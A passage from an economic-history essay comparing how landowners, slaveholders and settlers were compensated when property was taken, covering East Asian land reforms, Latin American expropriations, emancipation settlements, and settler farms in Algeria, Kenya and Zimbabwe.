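| Land transferred | About a third of all farmland | 24% of farmland, including public land | About 15% of farmland under the 1950 law |

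Japan's price of forty years' rent was worth only about two and a half crops, because the formula used a money rent from 1938. Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform* gives the figures. When the government set its land prices in the autumn of 1945, it was paying 150 yen for 150 kilograms of rice. A tenth of a hectare of average paddy yielded about 300 kilograms, worth 300 yen, and the state's average price for that much paddy was 760 yen. On paper, then, all three governments promised landlords between one and a half and two and a half years' harvest.

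Rent controls had already made the land less valuable to its owners. In a 1948 survey, Taiwanese tenants paid an average of 56.8 per cent of their crop in rent. The cap of 37.5 per cent cut a typical landlord's income by a third, four years before the state bought his land. The state's price of 2.5 annual crops equalled 6.7 years of rent under the cap, but only 4.4 years at the earlier rate.

### What inflation did to the Japanese bonds

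Japan's government kept its 1945 land prices until it had bought nearly all the land. Meanwhile, it paid returning soldiers and war contractors, and a state bank lent heavily to rebuild industry. Wholesale prices rose 55-fold between 1944 and 1948, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*.

Suppose the state valued a landlord's field at 1,000 yen in 1945 and gave him a bond for that amount in 1947. The table shows how much the 1,000 yen would buy, using yearly averages from a price index published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government.

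| Year | Wholesale prices (1934–36 = 1) | Value of ¥1,000 in 1945 money | Value of ¥1,000 in 1947 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 3.5 | 1,000 | – |
| 1946 | 16.3 | 215 | – |
| 1947 | 48.2 | 73 | 1,000 |
| 1948 | 127.9 | 27 | 376 |
| 1949 | 208.8 | 17 | 231 |
| 1950 | 246.8 | 14 | 195 |
| 1951 | 342.5 | 10 | 141 |

The landlord had lost 93 per cent of the original value before he received the bond, so payment in cash in 1947 would hardly have helped him. By 1951 the bond had lost 86 per cent of what was left, leaving about 1 per cent of the original value. A year's interest of 36.60 yen then bought what about 5 yen had bought in 1947. Prices stayed fairly level for the next decade.

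Measured in rice, the compensation also lost most of its value. In November 1946, a month after the law passed, 760 yen bought about 70 per cent of one year's crop from the land. Three years later it bought less than 9 per cent. Ouchi puts the figure for 1950 at about 5 per cent and concludes that the state had virtually expropriated the landlords without compensation. The buyers were entitled to pay over 24 years, but most hardly needed to. By June 1950 the government had spent 13.5 billion yen on administering the reform. The farmland itself would have cost about 8.5 to 14.5 billion at official prices, depending on how much of it was paddy.

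Landlords asked for higher prices, but the government refused. Williamson explains that an increase would have led sellers to hold out for more, given people who had already sold a grievance, and added to inflation. In September 1950, with the first transfers almost complete, the government freed land prices and planned a minimum of about seven times the old price. This helped later sellers, but not the landlords who had already sold.

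Many landlords sued, arguing that the reform violated their constitutional right to property. Japan's Supreme Court rejected their case in the 1950s. Former landlords kept lobbying the conservative governments that many of them supported, and in 1965 parliament voted them an additional payment but did not return their land.

### South Korea's rice bonds

South Korean landlords received bonds that promised a quantity of rice instead of a sum of money, which seemed to protect them better. The owner of a field that yielded 10 suk of rice a year (a suk is 144 kilograms) was due 15 suk, in five yearly instalments of three. But the government paid late and in cash, at its own official price for grain.

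The Korean War began in June 1950, three months after the final law. Wholesale prices in Seoul rose about 26-fold between 1950 and 1953. Park reports an estimate that, because of the delays, landlords' cash was worth only 44 per cent of the promised rice at official grain prices and 25 per cent at market prices. The owner in the example would have received enough to buy about 3.8 suk at the market. A bond for a fixed sum of won would have kept less than 4 per cent of its value by 1953. The link to rice therefore helped landlords, but only partly, because the state controlled both the date of payment and the rice price used in the calculation.

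Many landlords could not wait even for that. Landlords who had fled to the southern port of Busan sold their bonds at a discount to buy necessities. The buyers included new businessmen, who used the bonds to pay for companies the state had taken from the Japanese. Schools and religious foundations did better than private landlords because they received extra bonds that they could exchange for former Japanese property, whose value inflation could not wipe out.

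The state also kept much of what the new owners paid. Farmers paid in grain, which held its value while the government delayed the landlords' cash payments. The accounts that Park reproduces show that landlords received about 57 per cent of what farmers paid for their land. The government spent some of the difference on irrigation and other farm improvements.

Politicians had argued over the price for more than a year. A parliamentary committee sympathetic to landlords proposed three times the yearly crop, twice what the final law allowed. Even at that price, with the same delays and price controls, landlords would have received only about three quarters of one year's crop.

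Some landlords avoided the bonds by selling directly to their tenants. A drafting error in the law kept the government from stopping them. According to one estimate, tenants bought 643,000 hectares this way between 1946 and 1955, about twice the 316,000 hectares that the state distributed. Many tenants bought under pressure, but sellers received money before the war destroyed its value. They gained by selling early, as did the English landowners who sold before 1921.

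### Taiwan's payment in crops and shares

Taiwan's government bonds were also denominated in crops, but the state redeemed the rice bonds in actual rice, so inflation could not reduce their value. For example, the owner of a paddy field that yielded 100 sacks a year was due compensation worth 250 sacks, 175 of them in bonds and the rest in shares. With 4 per cent interest, the bonds paid about 21 sacks a year for ten years. Under the rent cap, the same field had earned him at most 37.5 sacks a year, and he could have kept collecting that rent indefinitely.

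The shares were in four state companies that made cement, paper and other goods. Kim and Wang write that both the bonds and the shares were undervalued, and that local elites soon acquired the shares. They also cite research showing that after 1954 the companies' boards consisted mostly of members of the pre-war local elite, not landlords who had been compensated with shares.

Taiwan Today, a government magazine, claimed that most former landlords had become merchants and industrialists. Its example was a man who sold 30 hectares to the state and opened a shop, where he earned more from textiles than he had from land. He was hardly typical, since about two thirds of the land that the state transferred in the third stage came from around 87,000 joint owners, who lost an average of little more than a hectare each.

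| | Promised, in years' crops | Received, in years' crops |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.5 | Under 0.1, at the November 1949 rice price |
| South Korea | 1.5 | About 0.4, at market prices |
| Taiwan | 2.5 | 1.75 plus interest, and shares of uncertain value |

### Why the landlords could not stop the reforms

The people who decided on land reform in Japan and Taiwan owned no land there. American officials planned Japan's reform before the occupation began, and Taiwan's Nationalist rulers had come from the mainland. In 1947 Nationalist troops killed thousands of people while crushing an uprising that Kim and Wang say was led by urban elites. Taiwan was under martial law during the reform, and its landlords had no army or foreign ally.

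Fear of communism gave all three governments a reason to redistribute land, since taking it from some owners seemed a good way to protect property in general. The Nationalists believed they had lost the mainland because the peasants supported the Communists, who promised them land. North Korea redistributed its land in 1946, and an American survey in the South found that 77 per cent of respondents favoured socialism or communism. American officials in Japan worried that poor tenants would turn to extremists.

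Landlords had the most political influence in South Korea. Their allies in the legislature blocked a reform bill in 1948, and their party was powerful in the first National Assembly. But many landlords had cooperated with the Japanese, which made them hard to defend, and by then the constitution promised land to the people who farmed it. The assembly voted down a committee's attempts to pay landlords more. Here an elected majority did limit what landlords received, although they lost much more because of the war.

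The Japanese who had owned land in Korea and Taiwan received no compensation. In South Korea, the American military government took over about 280,000 hectares of their farmland and sold most of it to tenants in 1948. In Taiwan, the state took the land of the Japanese sugar companies. These owners were rich foreigners who had already had to leave after Japan lost the war.

### What the farms lost without landlords

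Kim and Wang studied the effects of land reform in Taiwan by comparing about 250 townships in 1950 and 1961, using statistical methods intended to separate the effects of redistribution from other differences between the townships. The sale of public land raised rice yields, probably because farmers on former sugar land were free to plant a second rice crop. The break-up of private estates had no detectable effect on yields, though they should have fallen if landlords had been useful to farming. It seems to have created farms too small to support a family, which pushed workers, especially women, into manufacturing.

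Rice yields in Taiwan rose by more than 40 per cent over the period, and Kim and Wang attribute at most a sixth of that rise to the sale of public land. Their results challenge the common belief that land reform started Taiwan's economic boom. They also suggest that the landlords contributed little to the rice harvest, since removing them did not reduce it.

Landlords may have mattered more elsewhere. Park cites research that Korean landlords had paid for seed, fertiliser and equipment, which cost perhaps a fifth of the yearly crop, and that the new owners could not afford them. Rice output grew by 3.7 per cent a year in the 1930s and by 2.7 per cent a year between 1957 and 1969, though cheap American grain also discouraged farmers in the later period. *The Fable of Land Reform* similarly argues that leases in Japan let local elites lend to farmers safely, because they could evict anyone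 who did not pay. It concludes that banning most leases cut off credit and slowed productivity growth. Even if this is right, the loss was too small for any of the three governments to want the landlords back.

The reforms are also a problem for Assadi's argument that such seizures frighten other owners. The governments took land mainly from people who only collected rent, yet all three economies grew quickly over the next few decades, with plenty of private investment. Other owners may have felt safe because the governments announced a limit and largely kept to it, and because the reforms gave millions of families land of their own to defend. The economies might have grown faster without the reforms, but there was no general collapse of confidence.

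### Promises in Latin America

Landlords in Latin America lost far more land. Albertus's *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America* counts about 140 million hectares of private land that states expropriated between 1951 and 1990. His later estimate of 128 million is lower although it covers a longer period, so he must have revised his data or counted more narrowly. Dictatorships took the most, but they also varied more than democracies in how much they took, and a general might dispossess landowners whom his predecessor had protected.

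Most of these governments promised to pay owners the taxable value of their land, which was often far below its real value. If an estate worth $1 million is taxed at 1 per cent on a valuation of $100,000, the owner saves $9,000 a year in tax but loses $900,000 if the state buys the estate at that valuation. Governments could argue that landowners had declared these values themselves, though some were official valuations that were out of date.

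Mexico's 1917 constitution entitled owners of expropriated land to its tax value plus 10 per cent. President Lázaro Cárdenas alone distributed some 18 million hectares between 1934 and 1940, but few Mexican landlords received any compensation. Americans who had lost land did better because the United States pressed their claims, and Mexico agreed to pay them in settlements reached in 1938 and 1941.

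Bolivia and Cuba promised landowners long-term bonds, but almost no owner could collect on them. In both countries, a revolution had already defeated the army. Bolivian peasants were seizing highland estates before the government issued its reform decree in 1953, so the landlords had little left to bargain with. Fidel Castro's government passed its first land reform law in 1959 and soon took most other private businesses as well. American owners again had Washington's support, but this time it didn't get them paid. The United States imposed an embargo and officially recognised claims of almost $2 billion for property of all kinds, which Cuba has never settled.

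Guatemala's elected government began taking unused land from large estates in 1952, paying in 25-year bonds at the value owners had declared for tax. It offered the American-owned United Fruit Company about $600,000 for the first large block of the company's land, but the US government demanded almost $16 million. In 1954 a CIA-backed coup overthrew the government. Historians disagree about how much the company's land contributed to the coup, since American officials also feared communist influence. The new rulers returned nearly all the expropriated land to its former owners and evicted most of the peasants who had received it.

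Chile's landlords recovered only part of what they lost. A law of 1967 let the state buy large estates with a little cash and long-term bonds partly linked to inflation. Salvador Allende's socialist government bought estates much faster after 1970. After Augusto Pinochet seized power in 1973, his government returned somewhat less than a third of the expropriated land. It divided much of the rest into family farms or sold it, and many of the new farmers soon had to sell their land.

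### Peru's agrarian bonds

In Peru, the promise to pay landowners was still in force decades after the government that made it had gone. General Juan Velasco took power in 1968 and announced a land reform in June 1969. Over the next ten years, the state took about 9 million hectares. It paid owners a little in cash and the rest in bonds denominated in soles, Peru's currency. The bonds ran for 20 to 30 years and paid 4 to 6 per cent interest.

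Payments in the first few years had some value, but inflation made the later ones nearly worthless. In 1969 a claim for 1 million soles was worth about $26,000 at the official exchange rate. The government replaced every 1,000 soles with one inti in 1985, and every million intis with one new sol in 1991. One new sol was thus worth a billion old ones, and the claim for 1 million old soles had a face value of a tenth of a new cent.

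Payments had stopped by the early 1990s. In 1996 Alberto Fujimori's government passed a law that would have let it settle the debt at face value. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the law's main provisions in 2001, ruling that the state had to pay the debt's current value. But the court did not say how to calculate that value, and successive governments failed to pay.

The tribunal ruled again in 2013, telling the government to convert the debt into dollars and add interest at the rate on US Treasury bonds. The judges rejected an adjustment based on Peruvian consumer prices, partly because it would have cost the state too much. In 2014 the government published formulas for the calculation, which bondholders said produced only a tiny fraction of what they were owed.

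By then some of the bonds belonged to foreign investors. The American investment firm Gramercy had bought thousands of them from Peruvian holders between 2006 and 2008. Gramercy took Peru to international arbitration in 2016 under the trade agreement between Peru and the United States, and eventually claimed about $1.8 billion. In 2022 the arbitrators found that Peru had treated the firm unfairly, but awarded it only about $33 million plus interest. Peruvian families who had kept their bonds could not use the agreement, because it protected only American investors.

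The case shows that a court victory is worth little if the government can delay payment and choose the formula for calculating it. A return to democracy need not help the former owners either. Fernando Belaúnde, the president Velasco had overthrown, won the 1980 election but did not give the estates back. By then peasant communities and cooperatives held the land, and their members could vote.

### What made payment real

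Political power explains many of these outcomes, but not why Taiwan's landlords did better than South Korea's. Taiwan's landlords were weaker and had no party to represent them. The most likely reason is that paying them cost the Taiwanese state very little. Farmers paid for their new land in crops, which the state could pass on to the landlords, and some of the shares given to landlords were in businesses taken from the Japanese. Bonds paid in rice also let the Nationalists avoid printing money soon after their own hyperinflation. South Korea's government collected grain from farmers too, but it was fighting a war and kept much of the value for itself.

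Landlords in Japan and South Korea had weaker allies than those who had helped Irish landlords get cash, and they could not force the state to compensate them for inflation. Both governments wanted to end tenancy while upholding private property, and paying landlords in bonds let them do so without spending much. Governments took land without payment mainly from owners whose side had lost a war or a revolution. Bolivia and Cuba promised to pay owners, but the promises meant little because their governments no longer needed the owners as investors or feared them as opponents.

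Landlords recovered substantial amounts of land only in Guatemala and Chile, where coups made it possible. Many of the peasants there had held the land for only a few years and did not yet own their plots outright. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the reforms had created a large class of small owners, and taking back their land would have required a second expropriation.

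## Payment to slaveholders and serf owners at emancipation

British slaveholders received £20 million when slavery was abolished, as compensation for losing people whom nobody had any right to own. The enslaved people received nothing for the wrong the slaveholders had done them. Japanese landlords, who gave up their fields a century later, were paid in bonds that were soon worth almost nothing.

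Most lawmakers saw the owner as the injured party. Beauvois, in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, counts about thirty emancipations in the Americas between 1777 and 1888, which freed more than 7.5 million people. Many of these emancipations compensated owners with money, land or further years of forced labour. The table shows the terms of the main settlements, including Russia's.

| Settlement | What owners received | What the freed people had to give |
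|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1825 | 150 million francs, cut to 90 million in 1838 | The whole sum |
| Britain, 1833 | £20 million | Up to six years' unpaid labour, cut short in 1838 |
| France, 1848–49 | 126 million francs (about £5 million) | No fixed term of labour |
| Russia, 1861 | A price for the land they gave up | Payments over 49 years, written off from 1907 |
| Washington DC, 1862 | Up to $300 a person on average | Nothing |
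| US South, 1865 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Brazil, 1888 | Nothing at final abolition | Children born from 1871 could have to work until 21 |

Some contemporaries objected to paying slaveholders. The English campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick argued in the 1820s that the enslaved had the first claim to compensation. In December 1833 the founders of the American Anti-Slavery Society declared that slavery was a crime, so slaveholders should not be paid to end it, and that any compensation belonged to the enslaved. Other critics worried more about the taxpayer. History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-ownership* reproduces a print about John Bull, the cartoon Englishman, "Gulled Out Of Twenty Millions".

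### How British and French owners got their money

British slaveholders won their payment just as they were losing seats in Parliament. MPs who owned Caribbean estates, together with their allies, formed a lobby called the West India Interest. Baker (2024) explains in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* that the 1832 reform abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", where planters had been able to place their allies. Voters then elected more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition. About 60,000 enslaved Jamaicans had revolted the previous winter, and many MPs feared a civil war in the colonies.

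The owners could still cause trouble because they had friends in the House of Lords and controlled colonial assemblies whose cooperation the government wanted. Parliament withheld each colony's compensation until the colony had passed a suitable law of its own. The government first offered a loan of £15 million, but changed it to a grant of £20 million after the owners protested. Baker puts the grant at 40 per cent of government spending in 1833. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, puts it at about a twentieth of national product and thinks it probably did not cover the owners' full loss.

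Creditors wanted the money too, because many planters had mortgaged their estates to British merchants. The government raised £15 million through a loan led by the financiers Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and issued the other £5 million as government stock (Anson and Bennett, 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million of the stock and found that its recipients had sold almost all of it by 1844. British taxpayers finished paying off the debt in 2015.

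The freed people also bore part of the cost of their own freedom, through the forced labour that the act called apprenticeship. If an owner expected the same net income from a worker every year for 25 years, and discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, the rate Goldin uses for American slaveholders, the first six years would make up 48 per cent of the total value, and the first four 35 per cent. Because the act limited the hours that apprentices had to work without pay, the real figures were lower, but still substantial.

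France's planters had less influence over the law that ended slavery. A revolutionary government abolished it in April 1848, and an assembly elected by nearly all adult Frenchmen set the compensation a year later. Owners received 6 million francs at once and 5 per cent a year on a capital of 120 million. According to Bleriot's *La loi d'indemnisation des colons du 30 avril 1849*, owners due more than 1,000 francs had to put an eighth of their annual payment into new colonial banks in return for shares.

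The assembly seems to have paid partly because it thought France needed the planters. According to Portail Esclavage Réunion's *Compensation paid out to slave owners recorded in a database*, settlers were threatening to abandon the colonies. CNRS News' *Revisiting Colonial Slavery* notes that owners also needed cash for wages. But much of the money never reached a plantation, because the rights to compensation often ended up with merchants in France or with the owners' creditors (Kane and Bouissou, 2021).

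### Where the freed people paid

Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War had helped convince his government that serfdom was weakening the country. The state paid the nobles who had owned the serfs for the land that the serfs received, then collected the money from the serfs. Russia had no parliament to restrict the tsar's terms, but the nobles commanded his army and ran much of the countryside, and committees of nobles helped draft the reform.

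If a household had owed its landlord dues of 10 roubles a year, officials priced its land at about 167 roubles, the sum that would yield 10 roubles a year at 6 per cent interest. The state usually advanced the landlord four fifths of this, about 133 roubles, and the household repaid the state 8 roubles a year for 49 years. The household owed the remaining fifth directly to the landlord.

Russian serfs' payments were officially for land alone. The reference article *Redemption Payments* notes that households generally received less land than they had farmed before, and of worse quality, and that the payments often exceeded the cost of renting it. The price therefore included some compensation for the lord's lost power over their labour. Irish tenants, by contrast, bought their farms for less than their old rent. Russian villages were collectively responsible for the debt, which gave them a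 reason to stop members from leaving.

The Russian state was the nobles' main creditor. An old table in Chest of Books' *Serfdom In Russia* puts the total cost at about $325 million, of which $152 million went to cancel mortgages that nobles owed to the Imperial Bank. The government lowered the peasants' payments in the 1880s but did not agree to write off their remaining debt until after the revolution of 1905.

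Haiti's case was more extreme because the people who paid had already won a war against their former owners' country. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, then a French colony, revolted in 1791, and France abolished slavery there in 1793–94 without paying the owners. The Haitians defeated an army Napoleon sent to regain control and declared independence in 1804. In 1825 Charles X sent warships and offered to recognise Haiti if it paid its former colonists 150 million francs.

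Haiti had to borrow from French banks to pay. The original debt lasted into the 1880s, and Le Relief Haïti's *The French Parliament Examines the Process of Restituting the Double Debt* dates the final repayment to 1952. The Associated Press (2025) reported that President Emmanuel Macron had acknowledged the injustice and announced a joint historical commission, but had not directly addressed demands for reparations. Odigène (2026) reported in *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission* that the commission had published nothing by February 2026.

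### The American offer

The United States paid some slaveholders. In April 1862 Congress freed the enslaved people of Washington DC and offered owners who swore loyalty to the Union an average of up to $300 for each person, less than half the pre-war price. Commissioners approved all or part of 930 petitions, covering 2,989 people. The freed people could get up to $100 each, but only if they emigrated, according to the National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*.

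Political power can't explain why Washington's slaveholders were paid, because they had no vote in Congress and most southern members had left it. Abraham Lincoln wanted to persuade the four slave states that had stayed in the Union (Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri) to free their slaves too. He hoped that the Confederacy would give up once it saw that these states would never join it. He calculated that paying $400 for every enslaved person in those states and the capital would cost less than 87 days of war.

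On 12 July 1862 Lincoln asked the border states' congressmen to accept payment for gradual emancipation. He warned that otherwise the war would destroy slavery by "mere friction and abrasion" and leave the owners with nothing (quoted in the blog Random Thoughts on History, 2012). They refused, 20 to 8 (Ball 2013, *Appeal to Border-State Representatives for Compensated Emancipation*). The majority complained that Congress had provided no money. Some members professed to see the plan as a threat of compulsory emancipation, according to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Border States*.

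Their refusal could have seemed reasonable even on financial grounds alone. Suppose an owner valued a person at $620 before the war, the government offered $300, and refusing would leave him with either the full value or nothing. Refusing was the better bet if he thought slavery had more than a 48 per cent chance of surviving. That estimate would have been far too high. Ten days after the meeting, Lincoln told his cabinet that he planned to free the slaves in rebel territory.

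Maryland's slaveholders had once seemed especially safe. Under an 1837 provision quoted in Stohler's *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism*, the state could end slavery only with full compensation and unanimous votes in both houses of the legislature, before and after an election. In 1864 Maryland voters approved a new constitution that abolished slavery without payment. It passed by 375 votes and would have failed without soldiers' ballots. Missouri followed in January 1865, and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in Delaware and Kentucky that December. Apart from small sums for some enslaved men who had joined the army, the owners got nothing. They had not fought against the Union, but the government no longer needed to buy their loyalty.

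As late as February 1865, with victory near, Lincoln suggested giving the slave states $400 million if the war ended by April. He dropped the idea after his cabinet unanimously opposed it.

### Why nobody bought out the South before the war

Goldin estimates that buying the freedom of everyone enslaved in 1860 would have cost $2.7 billion. Financing this with 30-year bonds at 6 per cent would have required a yearly tax of about $7.25 for each white American, or 5 per cent of income per head. Economic historian Roger Ransom notes that payments spread over 25 years would have tripled the federal budget.

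The war cost more than a buyout would have. Ransom cites a later estimate by Goldin and Frank Lewis that put its direct costs at $6.6 billion, including $1.8 billion for the economic value of the dead and wounded. But nobody in 1860 was choosing between a war at that price and a buyout. Northern voters could leave slavery alone at no cost to themselves. Planters had little reason to sell, since slave prices had risen by about 5 per cent a year above inflation in the 1850s, and slave labour supplied about 31 per cent of white people's income in the main cotton states. Planters owed northern merchants a good deal, but the Confederacy stopped most repayments in 1861, so a buyout would have been the creditors' best hope only if the South had stayed in the Union.

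After the Civil War, Republicans feared that southern members would return to Congress and vote themselves compensation. Congress estimated that this could cost $1.6 to $2 billion, about half the value of all property in the South, according to Law & Liberty's *Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment and Compensation for Emancipation of Slaves*. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, therefore banned the federal government and the states from paying any claim for the loss or emancipation of a slave. It also cancelled the Confederacy's debts.

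### Property rules, power and the price of peace

Respect for property explains some of the payments. In 1823 the British minister George Canning insisted that abolition had to be fair to "the interests of private property", and many abolitionists accepted this. Goldin points to Venezuela, which awarded compensation in 1854 although its slaveholders were a small and minor group. Yet the United States went from paying owners in its capital to banning such payments within about six years. Other investors could tell property in people apart from property in land or factories, and this confiscation did not frighten them for long, as American industry grew quickly afterwards.

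American state constitutions suggest that property rules themselves depended on power. Stohler examined 81 drafted between 1776 and 1860 and recorded whether each required the state to compensate owners for property it took.

| Proslavery delegates at the convention | Constitutions | Share requiring compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and felt threatened | 21 | 86% |
| Present, and felt secure | 24 | 13% |
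| Absent | 36 | 64% |

Slaveholders who controlled a state mostly avoided these clauses, because promising compensation implied that the state could free people if it paid. South Carolina's planters preferred to restrict seats in the legislature to men with slaves or substantial land. Slaveholders who expected to lose control wanted the clauses, either to get a fair price or to make abolition too expensive. Stohler had to infer delegates' fears largely from historians' accounts, since the drafting committees rarely kept records. Many other people also wanted property protected, as the figure for conventions without proslavery delegates shows.

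British planters accepted payment for emancipation while their influence was declining but still considerable. Enslaved people outnumbered everyone else in their colonies by more than four to one, so the planters relied on British troops and could hardly rebel. Southern planters in the United States were powerful enough to raise an army, which made them less willing to settle. They risked war to keep slavery and ended up with less than the British planters did.

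Brazil fits this pattern less well, because its slaveholders had lost no war and landowners were powerful in parliament. An 1871 law had given slaveholders years of work from children born to enslaved mothers, and a small state fund had paid for some people's freedom. But in 1887 and 1888 thousands of enslaved people walked off the plantations, and the army did not want to hunt them down. Many planters in São Paulo freed their workers in the hope of keeping them, and others were already hiring European immigrants. Slavery had partly collapsed by the time parliament abolished it in May 1888. Indebted coffee planters near Rio de Janeiro still demanded compensation, but they were too isolated to get it. Many of them then stopped supporting the monarchy, which fell in 1889.

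The desire to avoid conflict probably explains more than the other two accounts. Britain paid for the planters' cooperation, and Lincoln offered payment to shorten a war. Haiti had beaten France on land, but twenty years later it could not stop a blockade and paid to prevent a new war.

It also helps explain why freed people received so little. They too could threaten revolt, but governments expected freedom to remove that danger. They had few or no votes when lawmakers set the terms, and lawmakers wanted them to keep working on the plantations. Money or land would have let them leave. In early 1865 the Union army settled thousands of freed families on confiscated land along the coasts of South Carolina, Georgia and Florida. Within months President Andrew Johnson had ordered most of it returned to the former slaveholders.

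## Settler minorities after majority rule in Africa

European settlers in Africa, like slaveholders, owned property that many people thought they should never have had. Colonial governments had taken the land from Africans by conquest or by law. When Africans won control of the state, many saw no reason to pay for stolen farms. Settlers replied that they had bought their farms legally, often from earlier settlers, and had built dams and barns at their own expense. In Zimbabwe, many farmers who later lost land had bought it after independence, after the state had turned down the chance to buy it first.

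Four of these minorities gave up power on very different terms. The figures are approximate.

| | Algeria, 1962 | Kenya, 1963 | Zimbabwe, 1980 | South Africa, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's share of population | 10% | Under 1% | 3% | 11% |
| Land it held | 2.7 million hectares, a quarter of the farmland | 3 million hectares, including much of the best land | 15.5 million hectares, 40% of the country | Two thirds of the country |
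| Main guarantee | Accords with France | British money to buy farms | Constitution agreed in London | Constitution agreed at home |
| When it ended | Broken by October 1963 | Main purchases over by about 1970 | Special limits expired in 1990 | Still in force |
| What happened to the farms | The state took all of them | Africans bought most of the mixed farms | The state seized over 5,400 from 2000 | State programmes transferred about a tenth of the land |

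### Algeria's broken guarantee

France began conquering Algeria in 1830 and confiscated land after revolts, including some 450,000 hectares after the rising of 1871. About a million Europeans lived there when the war of independence began in 1954. The war killed hundreds of thousands of Algerians and ended with the Evian Accords of March 1962 between France and the National Liberation Front (FLN). According to RCD's *Les accords d'Evian* (2025), the accords provided for a ceasefire, a referendum within three to six months, and guarantees that would apply if Algerians chose independence.

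The accords gave French nationals certain rights for three years, as CSVR's *Ceasefire Agreement between Algeria and France* notes. During that time they could decide whether to become Algerian citizens. The new state also promised not to take their property without fair compensation fixed in advance.

France was supposed to hold Algeria to these promises, but its army was leaving. The OAS, an underground group of settlers and soldiers who wanted to keep Algeria French, tried to wreck the truce with bombings and murders. Armed Algerians kidnapped and killed Europeans, including hundreds in Oran on 5 July. The French government had ordered its remaining troops not to intervene, according to the Musée de l'Armée in Paris. Most of the million settlers left by the end of the year.

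Farm labourers took over many of the empty estates, and the government confirmed their control by decree in March 1963. On 1 October President Ahmed Ben Bella nationalised the farms that settlers still owned, ending the three-year guarantee after about eighteen months. France protested but kept sending aid, partly because it wanted access to Saharan oil and to its nuclear test sites in the desert.

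Algeria's settlers had supplied most of the country's doctors, engineers and managers, but this did not save their property. Most had already fled when the state took what they left behind, and labourers who had occupied a farm would have resisted giving it back, so the FLN did not make a calm choice between the settlers' skills and their land.

French taxpayers eventually paid some of the compensation that Algeria had promised. A 1970 law compensated settlers for part of their losses, covering a smaller share of large claims, and laws in 1978 and 1987 added to these payments. Some families were still pursuing claims against France at the European Court of Human Rights almost forty years after independence, according to a decision reproduced by Lexploria (2001).

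### Buying out Kenya's settlers

Britain settled white farmers in Kenya partly to make a costly new railway pay. Business Daily's *How costly rail changed Kenya's destiny for good* describes how the government granted huge concessions to these settlers and to British-backed companies. Many Kikuyu lost land near Nairobi and became labourers on white farms. Their anger over land helped cause the Mau Mau revolt of the 1950s, which Britain put down with mass detention and more than a thousand hangings.

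When Britain accepted in 1960 that Kenya would have majority rule, the market for white-owned farms collapsed. Settlers feared that Britain would abandon them. Nation's *How land deals of the early 1960s came to haunt the country* reports that their pressure led Britain to seek a smooth transfer of farms, so that a sudden exit by settlers would not wreck the economy.

The result was the Million Acre Scheme. In December 1962 a minister told Parliament that Britain would provide additional grants and loans of up to £12.8 million to settle African smallholders on 200,000 acres a year for five years (Hansard, 1962). West Germany and the World Bank also contributed. According to The Elephant, Kenya's government bought a little over a million acres from 780 white farmers, an average of about 1,300 acres each. This was about 13 per cent of the settlers' land, but other Africans bought farms privately,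 often with government loans.

A steady buyer also gave settlers less reason to panic. Suppose a farmer can get £10 an acre today but expects only £2 once his neighbours are all trying to sell. He should sell at once, and if everyone reasons this way, the price falls immediately. If he knows the state will still be buying in three years, he can wait and see how the new government behaves.

Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first leader after independence, wanted many of the settlers to delay leaving because he needed their exports and Britain's aid. In 1963 he publicly asked white farmers to stay. The European population fell from about 56,000 in 1962 to about 41,000 in 1969, much more slowly than in Algeria. A later British loan of about £6.3 million, described in Hansard (1969), financed purchases from UK citizens until March 1970. Foreign companies kept most of the big tea estates, and some white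 families still own ranches.

African buyers bore much of the cost. The government lent them the money to buy their plots, and most fell heavily into arrears, according to *Introduction to problems of loan repayment on settlement schemes in Kenya*. Bildad Kaggia, a junior minister who had been imprisoned with Kenyatta, objected to making Africans pay for land that settlers had taken from them. He lost his post in 1964.

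Kenya's new rulers also used land bought from settlers as patronage. The government reserved the settlers' farmhouses, each with about 100 acres, for buyers who could afford them. Nation's *How Kenyatta government flouted loan deal* describes how rich and well-connected people took over farms meant for the poor, which infuriated Britain. When the director of settlement ordered a stop to these allocations, a more senior official overruled him. The settlers were paid, but many landless families got neither land nor redress. Disputes over who should have received the farms fed the violence in the Rift Valley after the 2007 election.

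### Zimbabwe's ten-year limits

A British company conquered what became Rhodesia in the 1890s, and a 1930 law reserved about half the country for whites, who made up roughly 5 per cent of the population. Land was one of the main causes of the 1970s guerrilla war. Britain brokered a settlement at Lancaster House in London in 1979, and Rhodesia became independent as Zimbabwe the next year.

The settlement let the state buy farms from willing sellers. The state could also force a sale of underused land, but only if it paid promptly, in a form the owner could take abroad. For ten years, parliament could change these rules only by a unanimous vote, and whites held 20 of its 100 seats for the first seven. Britain agreed to pay part of the cost of land reform, though it never gave enough to buy most of the farms.

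By 1990 Robert Mugabe's government had resettled about 52,000 families, far short of its target of 162,000. Many white farmers prospered. Commercial farms grew much of the country's food and earned about 40 per cent of its export income, so the government had good reason to let them keep operating.

The special limits expired in April 1990, and a 1992 law made compulsory purchase easier, but the government took relatively little land for the rest of the decade. The mass seizures began in 2000, soon after Mugabe lost a referendum on a new constitution that would have let the state take farms and made Britain responsible for paying for them. White farmers had helped fund the campaign against the constitution, and many of their workers supported the new opposition party.

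Veterans of the independence war then led occupations of white farms, with the state's encouragement. Parliament, where Mugabe's party held almost every seat, added the rejected land clause to the constitution in April. In the June election the party won 62 of the 120 elected seats and the opposition 57. Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled against the seizures later that year, but the government forced the chief justice into early retirement and appointed more sympathetic judges. In 2005 it changed the constitution again to stop owners from challenging the seizures in court.

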